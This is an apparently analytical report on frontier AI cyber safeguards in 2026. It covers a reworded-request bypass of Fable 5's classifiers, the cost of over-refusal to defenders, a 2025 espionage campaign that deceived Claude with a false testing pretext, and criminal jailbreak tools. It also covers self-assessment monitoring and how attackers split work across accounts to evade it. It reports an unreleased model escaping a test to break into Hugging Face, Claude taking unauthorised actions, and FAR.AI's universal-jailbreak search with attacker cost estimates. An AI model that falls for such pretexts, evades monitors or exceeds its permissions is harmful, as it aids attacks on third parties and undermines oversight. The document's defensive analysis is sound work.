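Amazon's experiment showed that q was above zero for known and planted flaws. Anthropic's comparison suggests that s − w was small for the same flaws. Neither measured q for hard flaws, so together they do not show what an attacker would gain from the same rewording when working with such flaws.

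There is good evidence that s − w grows with difficulty. In Anthropic's pre-release tests, Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grew from about 6 points at reproducing known vulnerabilities to about 80 at writing Firefox exploits. Open-weight models show a similar pattern. Kimi K2.7 could produce the exploit demonstration from Amazon's report. But the newer Kimi K3 succeeded on none of 41 samples when the US government's CAISI tested it on exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target, according to NIST. The most cyber-capable models succeeded on 20 of the 41 on average.

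A test on hard flaws would also need fewer attempts. By a standard calculation, a researcher would need about 2,200 attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 95% and 93%, but fewer than twenty on each if the rates were 60% and 10%. Suitable flaws are hard to find, however, because they have to be new enough that no model has read about them. The test's results would also be dangerous until someone patched the flaws.

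Anthropic replied to the government that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". This is well supported as a description of the results in Amazon's report, but extending it to what the technique could do with other code would require evidence on hard flaws. Anthropic may have collected such evidence during the talks, but it has not published any.

Officials were comparing different things. If the danger is whatever Mythos can do at full strength, as David Sacks argued, then GPT-5.5's ability to find a few simple flaws is not reassuring. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks also accused Anthropic of putting its consumer model ahead of safety. The government did not publicly resolve the disagreement when it lifted the controls. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's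 "alignment" with US interests.

Sacks's argument, like Anthropic's, is incomplete because nobody has published evidence that the wording that worked for simple repairs would also work for Mythos's most dangerous tasks. Anthropic therefore has the better case about what Amazon found. The government's worry about what else the technique might have made the model do was reasonable for officials deciding within a day, but nobody has tested it publicly. The trial that the blogger thezvi proposed would test it directly.

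### How open-weight models move the baseline

The weak model's success rate, w, rises whenever someone releases a better open-weight model, so the gain from a given bypass shrinks over time. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cybersecurity ability, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. If that lag held, abilities that Fable 5's safeguards withheld in June 2026 would be freely available around the end of the year.

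Open-weight models seem to catch up faster in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the best of them 93 days behind in early December. The two figures come from different tests and models, so the contrast is only suggestive.

The lag also depends on the kind of task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released the month before. On 70 short tasks that each required a specific skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. The lag had shortened from the six to ten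 months that AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025.

CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. Because Opus 4.6 was among the models that could produce Amazon's exploit demonstration, findings from two government institutes now give Anthropic's comparison some support. By June, an attacker could probably download a model able to produce the same demonstration. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper to use. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models always solved cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6.

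In late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Uren (2026) drew the broader conclusion stated in his title, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He had a strong case for simple flaws, but Kimi K3's failure on all 41 exploit samples indicates that the title went too far at the time for the most dangerous work. A delay of a few months can also help defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models.

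That advantage was shrinking by the autumn. Fasano and colleagues judged in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, an ability Anthropic had first announced in Mythos Preview five months earlier. In October, a study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. In June, one reason to play down Amazon's finding was that an attacker would still have to do difficult work to turn a fix into an attack, but by October a freely available model could do much of that work.

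In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported similar performance by the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones, although neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot AI had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. The tests measured attacks on networks rather than the discovery of flaws in source code, so they do not show that the two models are equal at the work in Amazon's report.

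AISI says the lag between open-weight models and the best closed models has broadly held, because both improved. Bypassing Fable 5's safeguards would therefore probably have given an attacker less of an advantage in December than in June, but bypassing those of the newest closed model could still put them several months ahead of anything they could download.

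## The retrained classifier and its cost to defenders

Fable 5 returned on July 1, 2026, with a new cyber classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also admits that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

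CAISI also tested the new safeguards. Anthropic reported its verdict, "extraordinarily strong", in one sentence, without saying how many attempts the researchers made or which techniques they tried. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported the change under a heading that called the safeguards "US-Approved", and the government was evidently satisfied enough to let the model back on the market. But CAISI's praise covered both the old and the new safeguards, so it doesn't show how much the retraining improved them.

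### What 99% on one technique implies

The 99% figure is the classifier's recall on a single technique. Anthropic has not said how many prompts it tested or how much they varied. If it applied the wording from Amazon's report to new pieces of code, the result is much weaker evidence than the same score on hundreds of paraphrases.

In either case, the figure doesn't show how often the classifier would block a new rewording. Classifiers learn from examples and tend to do best on text similar to those examples. In Fable 5's pre-release tests, for example, public bypass techniques failed, but UK AISI's own attack quickly got answers.

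A developer could test whether the classifier has learned to recognise the underlying task by training it on, say, nine ways of reframing a request and testing it on a tenth, then repeating the process until each of the ten had been left out once. A score near 99% on the omitted reframings would be good evidence that it had. Anthropic has not published a test like this.

The retrained classifier should still give some protection against close variants. Anthropic usually trains on paraphrases too, and the classifiers also check the answer, which rewording a request probably changes less than the request itself. Protection against a different task that happens to reveal the same flaw is much less certain.

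A 1% failure rate also matters more if someone can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. This is probably too pessimistic, because repeated attempts on the same code will tend to fail for the same reason, and Anthropic can look for long runs of blocked attempts.

### What it costs to catch a few more

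A small gain in recall can mean blocking many more benign requests. In an invented example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. One threshold catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the benign ones. A stricter threshold catches 99% and blocks 3%.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 950 | 990 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 10 |
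| Benign requests blocked | 9,990 | 29,970 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 8.7% | 3.2% |

The stricter threshold stops 40 more harmful requests but blocks 19,980 more benign ones, or about 500 for each additional harmful request stopped. The four-fifths drop in missed harmful requests will impress anyone responsible for preventing attacks, but programmers will notice that wrong blocks have tripled.

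Whether the stricter threshold is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. If a wrong block wastes five minutes, 500 of them waste about 42 hours, so the stricter threshold makes sense if stopping one harmful answer is worth more than a week of somebody's work. That is easily true for a working exploit for hospital software, but probably not for a list of simple flaws that a small, cheap model could also produce.

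The 40 extra blocks may also prevent far fewer than 40 attacks. If nine in ten of those users can get the same answer from another model, the classifier keeps it from only four of them, and the number of benign requests blocked for each user stopped rises to about 5,000.

This makes Anthropic's position in June rather awkward, because it had argued that the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, then accepted more blocks on ordinary programming to stop it. If that claim is right, the new classifier added little protection against what Amazon had found to justify those extra blocks. It is easier to justify as a precaution against what the same approach might reveal in harder code, or as a step needed to get the model back on sale.

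The example simplifies the remedy, because Anthropic retrained its classifier and retraining can reduce both kinds of error at once. In this case false positives went up, but Anthropic has not published by how much, so outsiders cannot fill in the table with real numbers.

### What users lose when a request falls back

A programmer whose request is blocked usually gets a weaker answer from Opus 4.8. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, software developer paddo (2026) recalls that many users thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it returned in July. An outside benchmark group reran its tests and found that the model had not changed, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

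Results for Fable 5.1, released in September, give some idea of the size of the loss. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation and formal proofs, and the areas paddo lists don't include cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same model with different safeguards. The gap amounts to three to four tasks. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the gap could be due to chance, but Anthropic attributes it to the safeguards. It describes the ones it used in the test as "earlier, less precise", so those in the released version may interfere less.

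The fallback can also make users less secure. Coding agents read files and web pages, where an attacker can plant instructions for the model to follow (prompt injection). In one of Anthropic's tests with a strong automated attacker, the safeguards passed 64% of requests to a fallback model. paddo points out that every successful attack came from a fallback model's response, and none from the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 wrote itself. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fallback model, because the classifier sends it the most suspicious requests. But someone doing legitimate security work may still get a weaker answer and less protection.

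### Defenders' complaints and Anthropic's reasons

Moussouris had predicted that trying to fix the behaviour would harm defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she writes that this "is exactly what happened" and quotes Anthropic's admission about coding and debugging. She argues that routine coding and debugging "is the daily work of defense."

She was right about the direction of the change, but neither she nor Anthropic has shown how much work the new blocks disrupted. Her post also cites Anthropic's remark that an early classifier was impractical because it refused too many harmless queries. That remark was about the 2025 prototype, so it is weak evidence about the much more precise systems that followed.

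Moussouris wants to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders and raise computing costs. She warns that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so the ones that most need help will be left with the weaker model. Her company sells help with managing vulnerabilities, which gives her relevant experience and a commercial interest in the subject.

Bianco (2026), of Cisco's threat-research group Talos, makes a broader complaint in *The safety penalty*. The "safety penalty" is the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work, such as analysing malware, and an analyst has to do it by hand. He argues that attackers avoid the penalty by choosing an open-weight model that doesn't refuse.

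Bianco's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company had to switch to the open-weight GLM-5.2, and the switch delayed its response. Bianco points out that Hugging Face could switch because hosting such models is its business, while most security teams could not have done the same.

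This is good evidence that a refusal can hurt a defender in an emergency, but it isn't evidence about Fable 5's new classifier, because Bianco doesn't identify the model that refused or say whether a classifier was responsible. His claim that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning weakens the case for strict safeguards, since attackers have alternatives, but it also means that a prepared defender loses less when a request is blocked. He recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and keep another model ready. Cisco sells security products and has an interest in how companies choose their defensive tools, though this advice is sensible.

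A refusal can also carry information in itself, as both Moussouris and CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* point out.

Anthropic accepted false positives mainly because the wide safety margin let it offer Fable 5's other abilities to the public instead of withholding the model from everyone. In its later post on biology, Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general release by weeks or months. This argument is reasonable for users who rarely touch a restricted subject, because they got a better model sooner. It is much weaker for security teams, who are most affected by the cyber blocks. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to settle in June, since it could not sell Fable 5 while the model was offline.

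### Narrowing what the classifiers block

The retrained biology classifier of August 2026 cut fallbacks by 85%, which shows how much a developer can gain by starting with a broad classifier and refining it. The change mostly helped doctors, nurses, and people asking about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

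The same pattern is likely in cybersecurity. A better classifier can learn fairly easily not to flag ordinary debugging, but it will still have trouble with professionals whose daily work looks like an attack.

Anthropic first relaxed its cyber safeguards in July with Claude Opus 5, a less capable model than Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, Opus 5's safeguards matched Fable 5's except that they allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, but it still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form in which most customers receive software. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. This is only a rough guide, since anyone can download open-source code, and a defender may need to check a supplier's program without having its source.

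The change is consistent with Anthropic's policy of treating flaw-finding as lower risk when other widely available models can do it. In Anthropic's test on open-source software, Opus 5 found a flaw in 79.4% of trials, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5 and 78.7% for Mythos 5.1. Once the public could use Opus 5 to find flaws, there was little point in blocking Fable from doing so. The models differed much more at writing exploits. Mythos 5.1 produced a working Firefox exploit in 245 of 250 trials, and Opus 5 did so in 131.

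By September, Anthropic openly allowed most of what had led to the June dispute. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safeguards, gave its automated attacker 24 files, each with a known vulnerability. The attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but never to produce a working exploit. Anthropic's policy permits both, and the results closely resemble what Anthropic said Amazon had found. Moussouris's argument that these were ordinary defensive requests therefore held up better than her prediction that nobody could block them.

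Anthropic also reported about 60% fewer false positives from the cyber safeguards in Fable 5.1. Its system card compares them with Fable 5's "at launch", before the July classifier added more false positives. To check the effect on defenders, Anthropic sampled cyber-related use of two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is more capable. Despite having fewer false positives, Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5 against Anthropic's automated red-teamer.

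The next reduction came in November with Fable 5.2. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing in Anthropic's own products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects account for nearly all blocks, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity.

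The two 60% reductions can't be combined into a fall of 84%, because the September figure covers false positives and the November one covers all blocks, including correct ones. A classifier can block fewer requests by making fewer mistakes or by letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's, which would rule out the second explanation, but Pogorelec gives no test result to support this.

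Fable 5.2 still blocks requests for penetration testing and exploit generation, and Opus 4.8 still answers in its place. Opus 4.8 was already the fallback in June, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since. The gap between the model users wanted and the one that answers has therefore grown, so each remaining false positive hurts them more than it used to.

### Access for vetted defenders

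With vetted access, a developer checks a person or organisation in advance and then relaxes the safeguards for them. The developer then doesn't have to judge permission from the text of a request, so its wording matters much less.

On October 6, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1. The programme previously covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. The post acknowledges that the safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models "block most cyber work", so for many security professionals, verification is still the only practical way to use its best models.

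*Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the announcement, describes three levels of access. The first, Defense Access, covers monitoring, incident response and malware analysis, and individual researchers can apply. Penetration testing requires the second, Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations. The third is Specialized Access. Each level has fewer blocks than the one before, but more identity checks and security requirements. All members must let Anthropic retain their data. Those with Defense Access must also switch to phishing-resistant logins by December 15 and stop using API keys, the reusable codes that let a program connect to a model.

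These rules address the main danger of vetted access, which is that a criminal who steals an account also gets its relaxed safeguards. They also exclude some legitimate users, such as a freelance penetration tester or a company that can't let an outside firm store its data. But individuals can now apply to the programme, which partly answers Moussouris's complaint that most defenders would never get Mythos.

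Anthropic has also tried giving defenders the model's results without letting them prompt it. Since August, customers on its Enterprise plan have been able to use Claude Security, a tool that runs Mythos on their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model. Claude Security is the most direct defense against reframed requests that Anthropic has offered, because its users can't write prompts and so have nothing to reword.

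It doesn't remove the dual-use problem, however. A list of flaws in widely used open-source code is valuable to an attacker even if it comes from a scanner. Anthropic describes the tool as scanning "code you own", so its safety depends partly on how well the company can enforce that. Software maintainers without an Enterprise plan have had another option since October, when Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models.

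## Misuse disguised as ordinary work, and monitoring after the answer

Amazon's researchers reworded a request to test a safeguard, but spies and criminals also disguise attacks as legitimate work. The best-documented case is from 2025, before Fable 5 existed. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group the company identifies as Chinese state-sponsored told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Anthropic had trained the model extensively to avoid harmful behaviour, but this story got it to take part in real break-ins.

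### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. The group had targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

The hackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model run programs and carry out long tasks. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based this estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, but gives no calculation. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. In one typical sequence, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

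The model also reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check everything it told them. The 80% to 90% of the work that the model did therefore includes work that was useless.

Besides using the false story, the group had its software divide each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate one at a time. Anthropic eventually detected the hackers because they kept going for so long. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, a rate no human tester could match by hand. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations. It doesn't say how long the campaign had been running before it was detected.

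This account comes entirely from Anthropic, which could observe only what the group did through Claude. The campaign predates Fable 5's cyber classifiers, so it shows that claiming a false purpose can work in a real attack, but not how well it would work against the newer safeguards.

### Criminal use in 2026

Mascellino (July 2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reported on Trim, a Russian-speaking criminal. Researchers at the security company Cato Networks had found Trim's posts on a Russian-language forum. In March, Trim described six ways of bypassing Claude Opus's safeguards, one of which involved posing as a legitimate auditor. By June 21, Trim was advertising an automated tool for finding weaknesses in websites. The tool was built on the same bypasses and a $4 grey-market access key.

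The tool combined Claude Opus 4.8 with GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, and 14 conventional scanning programs. Trim had also recommended several other models for cases where Claude still refused.

Trim, the seller, claimed that one of the bypasses worked in 90% of attempts. Mascellino reports no victims. The advertisement also mentioned a leaked Fable 5 system prompt, but this is not evidence that Trim had defeated Fable 5, because the Claude model in the tool was Opus 4.8.

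Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its cases include actual thefts:

| Who used Claude | Targets | Some of what they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Over 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority |
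| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Companies including an airline and software suppliers | More than a terabyte of data from one technology provider |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data and citizens' home addresses |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | European political parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |

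Anthropic says the way of working it first described in November 2025 has since spread to every type of attacker it investigated. It chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates also claimed to have collected legitimate bug-bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate had broken into and extorted. If this is true, a reference from either company would have been genuine. Identity checks are less useful when the same person does both authorised and criminal work.

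Only one case of misuse in the September report, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos models. This is encouraging for the newer safeguards, but Fable 5 was on sale for only about nine weeks of the nine months covered. Attackers could also use older models with looser safeguards, and Anthropic could report only the misuse it had found.

### Harm that no single message shows

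Checking whether a server is online, testing a login and sorting files are all routine IT work. An attacker can combine the same steps to break into someone else's network and steal data. A classifier that checks each exchange separately may correctly judge every step to be ordinary and still miss the attack.

A model's own behaviour can also get worse over a long conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) compared conversations of 11 and 101 turns. Under persistent pressure from the user, the safety rate fell to as little as 15% in the 101-turn conversations, and a safe first answer did not reliably predict safe answers later. A classifier might still catch an unsafe answer when it appears in such a conversation, but there may be no unsafe answer to catch if an attacker has divided the work into innocent pieces.

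Combining signals from one account over a day can help identify an attacker, even when each signal is far too weak to justify blocking a single answer. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of harmless conversations and only 30% of an attacker's, since most of them look routine. Each person has 20 conversations a day, and a reviewer investigates anyone with at least three flags that day. If the flags are independent, the reviewer will investigate about 96% of attackers each day but only about 0.1% of ordinary users.

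In practice, the flags are not independent. A penetration tester does similar work every day, so a monitor that flags one of their conversations will probably flag many. The classifiers already block penetration testers most often. An attacker can also spread the 20 conversations over ten accounts so that none reaches three flags.

Investigators therefore also have to look for connections between accounts. Anthropic says in its safety roadmap that stopping espionage "requires more than blocking individual AI outputs" and can involve studying patterns across many users. It aims to have a system by January 2027 that can investigate attacks with little or no human help, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

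A related analysis covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which automated safeguards and human investigators had together identified. High-risk users differed from the others in how they organised the model's work into a larger operation, and no longer in their technical skill. This kind of organisation is hard to judge from a single request. However, the analysis could include only users whom Anthropic had caught.

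### What later review can and cannot undo

When a review finds an attacker, the developer can close the account, warn the victims, give evidence to the authorities and train its classifiers on what happened. Anthropic did all of these after the 2025 campaign, but it could not take back the answers Claude had already given. It also found evidence that the hackers had passed their access to the victims' networks to other teams after the first break-ins, and banning the hackers from Claude would not have removed those teams.

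Some attacks also take only hours, so a daily review could easily come too late to prevent them. In one breach, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates began stealing data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. In another, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

Stolen API keys make an account misleading evidence of who is using the model. A thief can use the model at a company's expense, and the activity appears under the company's name. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign this way. In another case, a stolen key worked for about three weeks. A developer that bans the account may cut off the victim while the attacker switches to another key.

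Reviewers also need data to review, and some business customers don't allow Anthropic to keep theirs. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, describes an alternative that entered public beta in November. The system flags misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. This could help a company against stolen keys, since it knows what its staff normally do.

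Stored conversations can also reveal what happened while another safeguard was off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic later scanned the stored transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, although the scan may have failed to recognise some.

### How self-assessment works

Reviewing millions of conversations with a capable model is expensive. In October 2026, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, presented a cheaper method that Anthropic had used since June. The model that has just answered also assesses the conversation:

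1. Claude answers the user as usual.
2. The system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation.
3. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason.
4. The system keeps this assessment out of the rest of the conversation, so the user never sees it and it doesn't affect later answers.
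5. Each night, the system groups the flags by organisation. Accounts with several high-risk flags in one day go to Anthropic's safety team.

The last two steps come from 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of the method.

The method adds little computation because it reuses work the model has already done. As a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new word. Those results are still available when the answer ends. For a conversation of 20,000 tokens, for example, a separate classifier would have to process all 20,000 again, along with its own rules, while self-assessment might add 100.

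凤凰网 reports that self-assessment added less than 2% to the computation needed to run the model on real traffic. Anthropic's probe-based system for weapons questions adds even less, but self-assessment gives reviewers a category, a priority and a reason instead of just a score.

Anthropic trained Claude for this in two stages. First, Claude Mythos Preview used the full safety rules to write example assessments. Claude was trained only on these assessments, not on the users' harmful requests or the answers to them. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs, to improve the format and classifications of Claude's assessments and bring its priority scores closer to Mythos Preview's.

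Anthropic left all examples of cyberattacks or fraud out of the training data to see whether Claude had simply memorised the categories. Detection of the missing categories hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. Anthropic didn't leave out types of wording in the same way, so the test doesn't show how well Claude recognises a reworded request.

### What the detection rates measure

On Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues measured all of these rates against the stronger classifier, so the rates don't reflect harm that both systems miss.

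In an invented example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful. The stronger classifier flags 800 of them and nothing else, and self-assessment flags 78% of those 800, or 624. Nobody has measured how well self-assessment does on harmful conversations that the classifier misses, which here are the other 200. It could catch anywhere from 62% of the harmful conversations, if it misses all 200, to 82%, if it flags them all. The lower figure is more likely if the two systems miss similar conversations, which is quite possible because Claude learned to assess conversations from a stronger model.

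Self-assessment would also flag about 10,000 of the remaining conversations, so only about 6% of its flags would match the stronger classifier's. The true precision might be slightly higher, because this estimate counts any harmful conversation that only self-assessment caught as a false positive. Reviewers could not read every flagged conversation, so the priority scores and nightly grouping are important.

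The 78% probably includes conversations in which Claude refused, since the assessment is based on whether the user made a harmful request and records refusals separately. Blunt requests that the model refuses are probably the easiest to flag. The detection rate for harmful requests that Claude answered would be a more useful measure of protection against bypasses.

More capable models are much better at assessing themselves. 凤凰网 reports that, of four model sizes compared, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. The 96% is higher than Fable 5's 78%, which suggests the two tests used different conversations.

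### What self-assessment has found, and where it can fail

The misuse it has uncovered is better evidence of its value than the percentages. Zhang and colleagues say that it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In one investigation, it found that a single API customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. It has also flagged attempts to copy Claude's reasoning for training another model, and cases where Claude took actions the user had not authorised.

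Anthropic also tested self-assessment as a way of blocking requests immediately, but it only reduced attackers' success rate from 79% to 54%. An attacker who gets blocked learns which wording to change and can try again. Silent monitoring withholds that information but lets the answer through.

Legitimate security testers could easily collect enough flags to trigger an investigation. To prevent this, an administrator can list authorised work in the assessment instruction, such as research on a particular open-source system. Claude then accepts work on that system and still flags attacks on other targets. The hackers in the 2025 campaign supplied the claim of authorisation themselves, but the person asking for help can't simply invent this one because it comes from outside the conversation.

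O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the method has a model judge an answer that someone may have tricked it into giving. A small separate classifier may understand less, but the attacker's story has not already misled it. For example, the 2025 hackers' claim to be testing defences would still be in the conversation when Claude assessed it.

There is some evidence that a model can answer a request and still recognise it as harmful. In tests of older models, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the queries it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Asking the model to judge the request separately can therefore catch some of what it should have refused. This helps much less if the user's story makes the request look harmless, because the model may then misjudge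 it both times.

Anthropic acknowledges two further limits, according to 凤凰网. Claude inherits any blind spots of the model that taught it to make these assessments. A future model that learned to deceive people in its answers could also lie in its assessments, so self-assessment is a weaker check on misconduct by the model than on misconduct by its users.

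## Independent tests of safeguards across developers

Most published figures on how well safeguards work come from the companies that built them, and each company chooses its own test requests, attackers and definition of success. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. In the second half of 2026, three outside organisations published tests that put the same requests to several developers' models. The organisations were the non-profit FAR.AI, the testing and data company Scale AI, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

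### FAR.AI's search for universal bypasses

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) ranked four models by how hard it was to find a universal bypass for each. The models were Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, so the Fable 5 results apply to the retrained safeguards, not those at launch.

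The researchers broke known bypass techniques, most of them public, into 67 parts that software could recombine. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They tested these on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To count as universal, a combination had to get usable answers to at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area. The researchers dropped any combination that failed on more than half of the first eight requests, so most were never tested on all 72.

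| Model | Found by random search (of 1,000) | Found with expert guidance (of 500) | Average cost of one, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, although the expert had not tailored them to any particular model. None of these combinations reached the 75% mark on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that hundreds of techniques can reliably defeat one company's model but not reliably defeat another's.

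FAR.AI has working relationships with companies in the industry it ranks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, mentions that FAR.AI tests models for developers before release. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, is also an author of the leaderboard paper.

### What the dollar figures measure

The researchers calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what they spent on the random search on each model by the number of universal bypasses they found. This implies that the whole search cost about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

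A real attacker needs only one bypass and can stop after finding it. The 63 successes on Grok may also include many small variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time. This attacker tests each combination on eight requests, keeps it if at least half succeed, and then tests it on about a hundred to make sure it is reliable. Roughly,

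cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works

Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents, one combination in ten passes the first check, and one in fifty is reliable. The attacker makes 8 attempts with every combination and 95 more with each one that passes, an average of 17.5 per combination. Testing fifty combinations then costs 50 × 17.5 × $0.05, or about $44. The researchers raise the estimate when the working combinations are very similar, because the attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find.

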